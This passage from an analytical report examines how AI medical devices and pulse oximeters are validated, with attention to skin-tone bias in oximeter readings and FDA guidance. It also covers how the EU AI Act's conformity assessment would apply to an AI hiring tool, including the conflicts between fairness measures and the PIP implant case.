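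The title claims more than this method can establish. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically search for unregistered studies and could not open every summary. They counted peer-reviewed publications for only 12 devices, while Lin and colleagues searched by product and company name and found related publications for 272 devices in a smaller sample. The count of three is therefore best read as a minimum. But even if the search missed nine out of ten outcome studies, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of devices.

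The paper also uses the Epic sepsis alert to illustrate the danger of cleared but untested devices. That example is misplaced, because hospitals used the alert without any FDA clearance.

### Whether missing evidence predicts recalls

If poorly tested devices cause more problems, makers will probably have to recall them more often. A recall can mean repairing a device, correcting its software or removing it from the market.

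Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They linked 60 devices (6.3%) to 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a recall and a device as one event. Of those events, 79 (43%) occurred within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

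The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. The researchers estimate that 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, and that the rate then fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years. Recalls do tend to come early, but the 43% exaggerates this because many devices were too new to have had a late recall.

Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall.

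*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues analysed, gives reasons for caution. Makers had recalled 43 of the devices.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Record states that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
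| Record does not say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The recall rate was two thirds lower among devices with a clinical study, but this may not be due to the study. Recall rates differed even more between kinds of product. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone programs. A scanner that contains some AI can break in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list one recall for low battery life and another for lubricating grease that could leave marks on head scans.

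Missing clinical studies could be associated with recalls even if studies made no difference, because devices with hardware might both lack studies and be recalled more often than standalone programs. In a hypothetical group of 250 devices with hardware and 750 standalone programs, 12% of the hardware devices and 2% of the programs are recalled, regardless of whether they had a clinical study. If 80% of the hardware devices and 30% of the programs lack a study, the recall rate is 6.7% among devices without a study and 2.9% among devices with one.

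Lee and colleagues did not list hardware among the factors they adjusted for. Ren and colleagues adjusted for it and estimated that devices whose records did not mention a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices whose records did. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues describe this as a higher risk because their rule required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1.

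The analysis could also understate the effect of poor testing because it adjusted for reports of faults after sale. Poor testing may lead to faults, which lead to reports and then to recalls, so adjusting for the reports would remove part of that effect.

A company can recall a faulty device only after somebody notices the fault. A large company that investigates complaints may recall more products than a small one that doesn't. If software misses a small tumour, the hospital may never find out, or may blame the radiologist. Lin and colleagues found only 489 reports of adverse events, including one death, for all 691 devices, and doubt that voluntary reporting captures diagnostic errors well. Some of these errors do lead to recalls, since 109 of the 182 events in Lee and colleagues' study concerned diagnosis or measurement.

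The association is a good reason to examine devices without validation more closely, but it does not show that more validation would have prevented the recalls. A fairer test would compare standalone programs that do the same job. So far, only 14 of 664 programs have been recalled, which is too few for that comparison.

### Evidence that only the FDA sees

The FDA's reviewers may see demographic data, study designs and test results that the public summary leaves out, as Lin and colleagues concede. Abulibdeh and colleagues likewise accept that a lack of published evidence does not necessarily mean that the FDA's oversight was deficient, because the agency also monitors devices in ways that are not public. The 95.5% figure therefore describes only the summaries, and some of those makers may have tested their software on a suitably mixed group of patients.

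This reply could account for the 180 devices whose records did not show whether there had been a clinical study, but not for the 218 recorded as having had none.

The only defence for those devices is that they did not need one, which is plausible in some cases. If a scanner's new software only reduces noise in the image, laboratory measurements and a comparison of old and new images may be enough to answer the important questions. RAPS, a professional society for people who work on regulation, reports that two medical device industry associations, AdvaMed and MDMA, asked the FDA to make its draft advice on AI devices more tailored, because it focused on complex products and neglected simpler ones.

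Delay can also do harm. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* warned that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, among others, but holding a working stroke alert in a long trial does harm a patient whose stroke goes unnoticed for an hour without it.

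Trials of patient outcomes are especially demanding. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain kind of stroke die, and a triage tool would reduce this to 28%. A randomised trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 16,000 such patients. By the time it ended, the maker might have replaced the software. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose running outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after a device is cleared, but a trial with 2,000 would reliably detect only a much larger effect, such as a fall from 30% to about 24%.

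Demanding such a trial for every low-risk tool would be disproportionate. That objection is much weaker against tests that measure accuracy on new patients in ordinary clinics. IDx enrolled 900 people for such a test in about six months. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, which seems realistic for software that flags emergencies. Lee and colleagues suggest another option, a clearance that expires unless the maker supplies confirming data, which would let patients use a promising tool while the maker gathered that data.

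Publishing the data the FDA already has would cost even less. A hospital can't judge whether a tool will suit its patients if only the maker and the FDA have seen the test data. Some details may be commercially sensitive, but the ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds of the people in a test seldom are.

### Unfinished guidance and unseen refusals

In January 2025, the FDA published a draft of broader advice for makers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends what to document in an application and how to manage risks throughout a product's life. The FDA labelled the draft "Not for implementation", and even a final version would not bind companies.

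The FDA put the final version on its B-list for the 2026 fiscal year, a list of documents it publishes as resources permit. The document was still a draft when the year ended. On 1 October 2026 the FDA made it a top priority for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI, after publishing a discussion paper in August.

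Two other guidance documents may matter more for 510(k) clearance, one on choosing a predicate and one on using clinical data in 510(k) applications. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists both as "under construction". Clear advice could discourage makers from relying on weak predicates and show them when tests on past scans are not enough.

None of the surveys covers devices that the FDA turned down, because the agency's public list contains only devices it authorised. The FDA rarely makes refusals public, and a company that expects one can withdraw its application. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the FDA rejects a claim about an AI device's accuracy, or what was wrong with the evidence.

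The FDA's warning letters are public, but they often deal with other problems. RAPS's *FDA warns firms for marketing unauthorized devices, shoddy complaint handling* describes letters to companies that sold breathing machines for sleep apnoea without authorisation, or that wrongly treated their products as exempt from 510(k). No prominent letter seems to concern an unsupported accuracy claim for an AI imaging tool. This may be because makers keep their claims within the evidence, or because the FDA seldom checks those claims once a device is on sale. If the FDA published its reasons for refusing applications, with company names removed, other makers and hospitals could learn what kinds of evidence it considers inadequate.

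## Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. It is far older and simpler than AI imaging software. Makers usually get both onto the American market by comparing them with an earlier device, but outside researchers have checked oximeters much more thoroughly. Makers claim that an oximeter's readings are accurate enough to warn staff when a patient needs oxygen. The claim holds less well for people with dark skin, which is discrimination in the sense of group bias. Oximeters tend to give them higher readings and so miss more cases of low oxygen.

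### How two colours of light give an oxygen reading

An oximeter estimates saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light and less infrared light than haemoglobin with oxygen. The usual finger clip works as follows:

1. Two small lamps shine red light (a wavelength of 660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger, and a sensor measures how much gets through.
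2. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, which dims the light slightly. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part.
3. It divides the red result by the infrared result to get a ratio, R.
4. It converts R into a saturation, using a curve that the maker has fitted to blood samples from volunteers.

A common textbook approximation of that curve is saturation = 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.80 gives a reading of 90%.

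Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, and it absorbs more red than infrared. Because skin does not pulse, step 2 would cancel out this absorption exactly if each lamp emitted a single wavelength. Real lamps emit a narrow band, and melanin removes more of the shorter wavelengths in the red band. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of the longer wavelengths that remain, so the red pulse looks weaker, R falls and the reading rises. If R fell from 0.80 to 0.72, the device would show 92% instead of 90%.

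This explanation fits a simulation described in *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*, in which the width of the lamp's band affected the size of the bias. But skin colour is probably not the only cause. An FDA advisory panel concluded in 2022 that other factors, including poor circulation, explain some of the difference between groups.

### The 2013 guidance and its single accuracy figure

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013) recommended a laboratory study in which healthy volunteers breathe gas with reduced oxygen and the maker compares each oximeter reading with the oxygen saturation of arterial blood drawn at the same moment. The FDA asked for at least 200 of these paired measurements from at least ten volunteers. Two of the volunteers, or 15% if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented", but the guidance gave no scale for judging this. A company that built another maker's cleared oximeter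 into its product could cite the earlier clearance instead of running an accuracy study.

The main result was one figure for all volunteers together, the root-mean-square error, or Arms:

Arms = √[average of (reading − true saturation)²]

For a finger clip, the root-mean-square error (Arms) should be no more than 3% across saturations from 70% to 100%. According to the FDA, when Arms is 2% to 3%, about two thirds of readings fall within two or three percentage points of the blood test, and about 95% fall within four to six.

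One clearance record copied by Innolitics describes a study of 12 volunteers, half of them with dark skin, and more than 400 pairs of readings. That is well above the minimum, but the record gives only one Arms figure, 2.08%, for all the volunteers combined.

Such a figure can hide errors that affect only some people. In a hypothetical test, a maker takes 20 readings from each of ten volunteers, and the device consistently overestimates the blood oxygen of the two with dark skin.

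| Volunteers | Readings | Average error | Scatter (standard deviation) | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with light skin | 160 | 0 points | 2.0 points | 2.0% |
| Two with dark skin | 40 | +3 points | 2.0 points | 3.6% |
| All ten | 200 | +0.6 points | 2.3 points | 2.4% |

The device passes easily, although it would fail if tested on the dark-skinned volunteers alone. It would still pass, with an Arms of exactly 3%, if it overestimated their oxygen by five percentage points.

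A three-point error can matter a great deal when a patient's oxygen saturation is near the level at which staff act. Suppose the true saturation is 87%, which is dangerously low, and this device's errors follow a normal distribution. The chance that it shows a reassuring 92% or more is below 1% for a light-skinned patient and about 16% for a dark-skinned one.

The FDA also asked for graphs of each volunteer's errors, so an attentive reviewer might have noticed the pattern. But oximeter errors also vary among people with the same skin colour, so 40 readings from two people are evidence about only those two. If the average error typically varies by 1.5 points from one person to the next, a comparison of two volunteers with eight has a margin of error of more than two points. A reviewer could reasonably have attributed a three-point difference to skin colour, but not a difference of one or two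 points.

### Hidden low oxygen in hospital patients

Researchers first reported problems with pulse oximeters in people with darker skin nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The problems became widely known in December 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine. They looked for hidden low oxygen, which they defined as a true saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%.

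The study used hospital records to compare oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken no more than ten minutes apart. The Michigan records covered 276 Black and 1,333 white adults receiving extra oxygen between January and July 2020. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, the blood test showed low oxygen for 88 of 749 readings from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). Older records from intensive care units in 178 hospitals showed a similar pattern.

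These percentages are the share of reassuring readings that were wrong, which depends on how common low oxygen was in each group as well as on the oximeter's accuracy. If the Black patients were sicker, they would have had more hidden cases even with an unbiased device. But adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation barely changed the Michigan result. The AUC, which does not depend on how common low oxygen is, was also lower for Black patients, 0.84 compared with 0.89.

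Later studies mostly found a gap in the same direction, though it was often smaller. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) examined 30,039 pairs of readings from American veterans outside intensive care. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* covered 1,061 children.

| Patients | Hidden low oxygen, Black patients | Hidden low oxygen, white patients |
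|---|---|---|
| Adults on extra oxygen, Michigan | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Intensive care, 178 hospitals | 17.0% | 6.2% |
| Veterans outside intensive care | 19.6% | 15.6% |
| Children in hospital | 9.6% | 5.8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Valbuena and colleagues counted all readings of 92% or more, while the first two rows exclude readings above 96%.

Valbuena and colleagues also estimated that the bias had hidden low oxygen in Black veterans an extra 573,000 times over seven years. That number is probably much too high. The researchers assumed that low oxygen was as common in all 54 million readings as in the few with a matching blood test, but doctors order those tests mainly for patients they are worried about.

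*Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* classified patients at one hospital by skin colour instead of race and found no clinically significant difference in oximeter performance. But 90% of the measurements came from patients in the lighter part of the skin-colour scale, and all were taken with one advanced type of oximeter. Some devices may be much less biased than others, or the study may have had too few dark-skinned patients to detect a problem.

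### Effects on treatment

A falsely high reading can delay treatment, because staff often give oxygen or admit patients when the reading falls below a set level. The extent of the harm is harder to show. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found fairly consistent evidence that patients with hidden low oxygen do worse than other patients. This may be partly because they are sicker to begin with. The review also found some evidence that, among these patients, Black patients receive poorer treatment than white patients, but it describes the research as too limited and inconsistent for firm conclusions.

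The bias may also affect diagnosis. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a sleep study in which scoring based on oxygen levels identified about 20% fewer breathing interruptions in Black participants than in white ones. A patient whose sleep apnoea looks milder than it is may not get treatment.

People rarely report such errors to the FDA, since a nurse who sees a reading of 94% has no reason to suspect a fault. In slides for its 2022 panel, the FDA counted three reports of inaccurate readings that mentioned African American race and three that mentioned skin pigmentation.

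### Laboratory studies and hospital studies

In laboratory studies, researchers control the volunteers' oxygen levels and take a blood sample at the same moment as the oximeter reading. This isolates the device's error, but the volunteers are few and healthy, with good circulation. Hospital records cover thousands of sick people, but a patient's oxygen level can change between the reading and the blood test, and the records give race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour.

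Valbuena and colleagues' figures imply an Arms of about 7% for white patients and 8% for Black patients, more than twice the clearance limit. Some of that error must come from the patients and the record-keeping. But poor timing doesn't explain the racial gap, which was about the same when the researchers used only pairs of readings recorded within two minutes of each other.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of these weaknesses. The study tested five cheap fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to Covid patients for use at home. Staff in 24 intensive care units took readings from 903 patients immediately before drawing blood, and measured the patients' skin colour with an instrument.

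All five models gave higher readings on darker skin. The average difference was only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, but it made missed cases much more common. The health service had told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Among patients whose true saturation was 92% or lower, the models wrongly showed more than 94% in 1% to 27% of readings on light skin and 8% to 62% on dark skin. Depending on the model, this error was between 2.3 and 7.1 times as common on dark skin.

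Dark-skinned patients also had fewer false alarms, because a device that reads higher gives fewer low readings, whether correct or not. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the view that oximeters simply work worse on dark skin. All five models read too low at high saturations, so the upward shift could bring a reading there closer to the true value. But a missed case of low oxygen is usually more dangerous than a false alarm, and the AUC also tended to fall as skin got darker.

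Root-mean-square error (Arms) showed no clear pattern by skin colour, because it was mostly random scatter. A reviewer could therefore have calculated it separately for each group and still missed the problem. The share of low-oxygen cases that the device misses in each group is a more useful measure.

The patients in the study were critically ill. Such patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can increase the bias, so the devices may do better on people at home. The results also do not apply directly to the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use. But Martin and colleagues cite a laboratory study of 11 fingertip models in which nine did worse on the volunteers with the darkest skin and five had an Arms above 3%.

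### The 2025 draft

In January 2025, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposed much stricter testing. The proposal followed a public warning in 2021, two advisory panels and a discussion paper.

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Pairs of readings | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
| Skin colour | Two volunteers or 15% with dark skin | At least a quarter of volunteers in each of three skin-tone groups |
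| Arms | Up to 3% or 3.5%, depending on the sensor | Below 3% for all sensors, including the margin of error |
| Difference between groups | No limit | Below 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and below 3.5 points from 70% to 85% |

Testers would sort volunteers with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, and also measure their skin with an instrument. The instrument gives the individual typology angle, which is higher for lighter skin:

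angle = arctan[(L − 50) ÷ b]

where L is the skin's lightness and b its yellowness. The limits on differences apply both to the three groups on the chart and to a change of 100 degrees in the angle.

The separate limit matters more than the number of volunteers. If a quarter of the 150 had dark skin and the device overestimated their oxygen by four points, with the same scatter as in the invented example, the pooled Arms would be 2.8% and the device would pass on that measure. The larger sample is still needed to distinguish a real difference between groups from chance.

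Martin and colleagues think the limit of 1.5 points may be too loose, because differences this large or smaller were associated with many more missed cases in their study. The draft requires the whole margin of error to fall below the limit, so a device with a true difference of 1.4 points would usually fail, but one with a difference of 0.8 could pass. If the second device's readings had a standard deviation of two points, it would read at least three points too high about 7% of the time on light skin and 14% on dark skin. A limit on missed cases in each group would address this problem more directly.

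The volunteers would still be healthy adults, so passing would be weaker evidence of accuracy in patients with poor circulation. Michael Lipnick and other oximeter researchers call the draft a great step forward but warn that it could have unintended negative consequences if it isn't refined, according to Medical Brief. One obvious risk is that a study with 15 times as many volunteers, each with a tube in an artery, would raise the price of cheap devices or delay better ones. That is a reason to let makers share test data for similar sensors, as the draft does, but not to go back to testing on two dark-skinned volunteers.

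### What happens to oximeters already on sale

The draft would not take any existing oximeter off the market. The FDA asks makers to gather data on skin colour for devices it has already cleared and to submit the results in a new 510(k). If only the label has changed, the agency intends to finish its review within 30 days. A device that passes could carry a statement that it performs comparably across skin tones, and the FDA would publish a list of these devices. Undark (2025) reports that the agency expects some current models to pass without substantial changes.

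The list would help hospitals choose devices, but it would not show whether an unlisted device had failed testing or its maker had never tested it. Makers of existing devices could also ignore the request, since FDA guidance is not binding.

None of this is in force yet. In its plans for fiscal 2026, the FDA listed the oximeter guidance only as "under construction". Taylor reports that in October 2026 the agency moved the final version to its B-list of second-tier priorities for the next 12 months. Six years after the Michigan letter, the FDA's most recent final guidance is still the one from 2013.

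Some makers already advertise better performance on dark skin. Medtronic describes a newly cleared processor as designed to support more consistent readings across skin tones, which is a statement of purpose, not a measured result. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an Arms of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones" for a Philips sensor. That is well within the limit, but it is another pooled figure. If a quarter of the volunteers had dark skin and the readings scattered by 1.4 points, an Arms of 1.6% would be compatible with an overestimate of 1.5 points in that quarter. To rule this out, a hospital would need the average error for each skin-tone group, which the draft recommends printing on the label.

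## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require providers of many AI systems to examine them for group bias before sale. American regulators still only recommend, in an unfinished draft, that oximeter makers report accuracy separately for people with light and dark skin.

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications and gives the recruiter a ranked list of applicants. The company claims that the tool treats applicants alike whatever their sex or ethnic background, so the claim is about discrimination in the equality-law sense. To sell the tool in the EU, the company must complete a conformity assessment, which it carries out itself.

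These duties do not start until 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so there is no record yet of claims passing or failing the assessment.

### Whether the hiring tool is high-risk

The Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text. The recognition software in a loitering munition therefore needs no conformity assessment, though it may need an Article 36 review. If the maker also sold that software to a company that counts traffic, the exclusion would not cover the civilian use.

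Article 6 makes a civilian system high-risk in two situations. In the first, the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires a third-party assessment. In the second, the system's use is listed in Annex III. The hiring tool falls into this second group because the list includes analysing job applications and evaluating candidates.

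A provider can still conclude that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects departures from earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- it only prepares for an assessment.

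A program that converts CVs into a common format could qualify for the exception. Systems that profile people never qualify, and profiling includes using personal data to predict how well somebody will perform at work, which rules out the ranking tool.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's sales materials and statements. A vendor that advertises a tool for finding the best candidates would therefore struggle to defend a technical file that describes the tool's ranking as mere sorting.

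The provider makes this decision alone and must document it before sale. The Commission wanted to stop requiring such providers to register their systems. Niestadt records that campaign groups asked lawmakers in February 2026 to restore the registration requirement, and that the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, argued that the provider's classification should not remain purely internal.

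The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) keeps registration but shortens the form by deleting the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. The public will be able to see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks the system meets it. National authorities can still demand the full assessment.

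### What the provider has to show

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for a high-risk system. For the hiring tool they come to roughly this:

| Subject | What the provider must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; test against measures and thresholds set in advance | The measures, the thresholds and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
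| Data and bias (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and act on it | How many people from each group, and how much bias may remain |
| Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12, Annex IV) | Record the design, data and tests, with accuracy for specific groups as well as overall; make the tool log events automatically | Which measures of accuracy to use |
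| Information for the employer (Article 13) | State the tool's accuracy and limits and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups | When group figures are appropriate |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let a recruiter understand, question and override the ranking | How many rejected applications anyone reads |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and keep to it | What level is appropriate |

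Requiring thresholds to be set in advance stops a provider from running the tests first and then choosing whichever measure makes the tool look best. Annex IV also requires dated and signed test reports, so an inspector could later check the order of events.

Human oversight offers limited protection here. If 1,000 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 50 highest-ranked applications, the recruiter can reject a poor candidate whom the tool ranked too high, but will never see a good one whom it ranked 600th. Hospital staff have the same problem with patients whom a sepsis alert misses. A provider could make oversight more useful by advising employers to also read a random sample of the low-ranked applications.

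### When two fairness measures disagree

The Act requires the provider to examine bias but does not specify a measure or a numerical limit. One common measure compares the share of each group that the tool shortlists. Another compares each group's error rates, meaning the share of suitable applicants the tool misses and the share of unsuitable ones it shortlists.

In a hypothetical test, 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for similar jobs. According to the employer's records, 500 applicants in group A and 300 in group B are suitable. The provider tries two versions of the tool. Version 1 uses the same cut-off score for everyone, and version 2 lowers it for group B.

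| | Version 1, group A | Version 1, group B | Version 2, group A | Version 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable and shortlisted | 400 | 240 | 400 | 285 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 50 | 70 | 50 | 165 |
| Share of the group shortlisted | 45% | 31% | 45% | 45% |
| Suitable applicants missed | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 10% | 10% | 10% | 24% |

Version 1 has identical error rates in both groups, so it shows no group bias. But it shortlists group B only 69% as often as group A. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Version 2 shortlists both groups equally often, but it is four times as likely to miss a suitable applicant from group A as one from group B.

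More careful engineering would not remove this conflict. The share of a group that the tool shortlists is

(sensitivity × share suitable) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share suitable)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the gap between their shortlisting rates is

(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in the share suitable

For version 1, the gap is (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) × 0.2, or 14 percentage points. It disappears only if the two groups have the same share of suitable applicants, or if the tool does no better than chance.

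The error rates also depend on who decided which applicants were suitable. Suppose group B really had 500 suitable applicants, but the managers whose ratings the provider used had overlooked 200 of them. If version 1 shortlists those 200 at the same 10% rate as everyone else rated unsuitable, it shortlists 260 of the 500, or 52%. The provider's test would still show 80% for both groups. Error rates are a good measure of fairness only if the record of who was suitable is fair, and hiring records often aren't.

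A provider could choose either measure, set a threshold, pass its own test and declare that the tool complies. The employer would still have to obey equality law, which the Act does not replace. EU law forbids a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage (indirect discrimination), unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. The gap in version 1 could break that rule if the score has little to do with the job. Version 2 treats applicants differently because of their group, which may be direct discrimination unless it falls within the narrow exceptions for positive action.

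Leaving a single legal limit out of the Act is defensible, because such a limit would have to favour one measure over the other for every kind of job. Letting the provider report only one measure is harder to defend. If the Act required figures for both, with the number of people they are based on, employers could see how the measures disagree and decide what to do about it.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

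The provider needs to know which group each applicant belongs to in order to calculate any of these figures. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which companies may not normally process. Sex and age are not special categories, so bias between men and women is legally easier to test for than bias between ethnic groups.

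The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. An employer who buys the hiring tool can therefore test it on its own applicants, who may differ greatly from the provider's test group.

The organisation may process the data only when strictly necessary, and only if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be good enough. It must restrict and record access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias. It must also write down why it needed the data.

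According to Niestadt, the technology industry association CCIA Europe welcomed the wider permission, while the consumer organisation BEUC objected to extending it to all AI systems. A European doctors' association wanted the strict necessity standard restored, and the final text contains it. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, James Davenport, who leads the working group on data and bias standards, raised the practical problem of how to turn phrases such as "strictly necessary" into a technical standard.

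The wider permission seems worth the privacy risk for hiring tools, because correcting a bias requires measuring it. But it doesn't require employers to test anything, and bias against small groups will remain hard to detect. If a provider's test includes only 30 suitable applicants from a minority and the tool finds 24 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 63% to 90%. That test could miss a serious bias, and the Act sets no minimum sample size.

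### Self-assessment and the CE marking

For the hiring tool, as for most uses in Annex III, the provider follows the internal procedure in Annex VI and then completes the formalities:

1. It checks that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets the Act.
2. It examines its own technical documentation against the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.
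3. It checks that the way it actually developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements.
5. It registers itself and the tool in the EU database.

No outsider takes part in these steps. An employer can infer from the CE marking on a hiring tool that the provider has declared the tool lawful, but not that an independent laboratory has tested it.

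The EU database could be more useful than the CE marking. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, a tool's entry includes its declaration of conformity and its instructions for use, which must state its accuracy. If the provider judges it appropriate, the instructions also give figures for specific groups of people, which a rejected applicant could look up. The database's usefulness will depend largely on how often providers judge these figures appropriate.

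A provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or one that alters the intended purpose. If the first assessment covered a planned round of retraining, the provider can release the retrained model without another assessment. American device makers can do much the same under a change plan, but the FDA has to authorise that plan, whereas the provider here approves its own.

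Outside checks happen mainly after a system is sold. A market surveillance authority can demand the provider's documentation, and a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Under the amendment, national bodies that enforce equality law can get the documentation through that authority. An equality body that receives complaints about the hiring tool could then compare the provider's bias tests with the complainants' experience.

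### When a notified body takes part

Among the systems listed in Annex III, only certain biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body. These include systems that identify people at a distance by their faces, sort them by sensitive characteristics, or infer their emotions. A provider may still assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements. Those standards do not exist yet, so if the duties applied today, the provider would need a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

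Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. It later carries out periodic audits.

Medical devices come under the Act through EU device law, which already requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software. The same body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of that assessment, so the maker does not need a separate procedure. The amendment lets bodies approved under device law do this work if the authorities have checked their independence and competence in AI, but the bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

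An outside body would therefore review a European retinal scanner's data and bias testing, but not the hiring tool's. The difference reflects the history of product law more than the size of the harm. Faulty hiring software can also do real harm, for example by rejecting the same person for dozens of jobs.

### What the PIP implants showed about notified bodies

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants throughout the EU with a CE marking. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system and design file. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in that file. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

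TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device may not comply must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, and left it to national law to determine when a patient can claim compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected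 Schmitt's claim. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case that other women had brought.

The ruling leaves a gap when a fraud is well hidden, because the duty to investigate begins only once there is reason for suspicion. Lawmakers later narrowed that gap for medical devices, and the current law requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, along with tests of samples.

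An AI provider could do something similar to PIP by documenting one version of a model and selling another. This could also happen by accident, if a developer retrains a model and forgets to update the documentation. Annex VII of the AI Act lets a notified body run extra tests during its audits but does not require unannounced audits. To detect such a switch, a notified body should test the version customers are using rather than a copy the provider sends.

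*Schmitt* concerned an older law on medical devices, so applying it to AI is an inference. If it does apply, a published study that found more errors for one ethnic group would probably oblige the notified body to investigate. The hiring tool has no notified body, so only the authorities could investigate such a finding.

### The proposal to move medical devices

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of EU device law that would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, which lists EU product laws. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A. Most of them do not apply directly to products covered by Section B, so lawmakers or the Commission must write equivalent rules into the law on each product.

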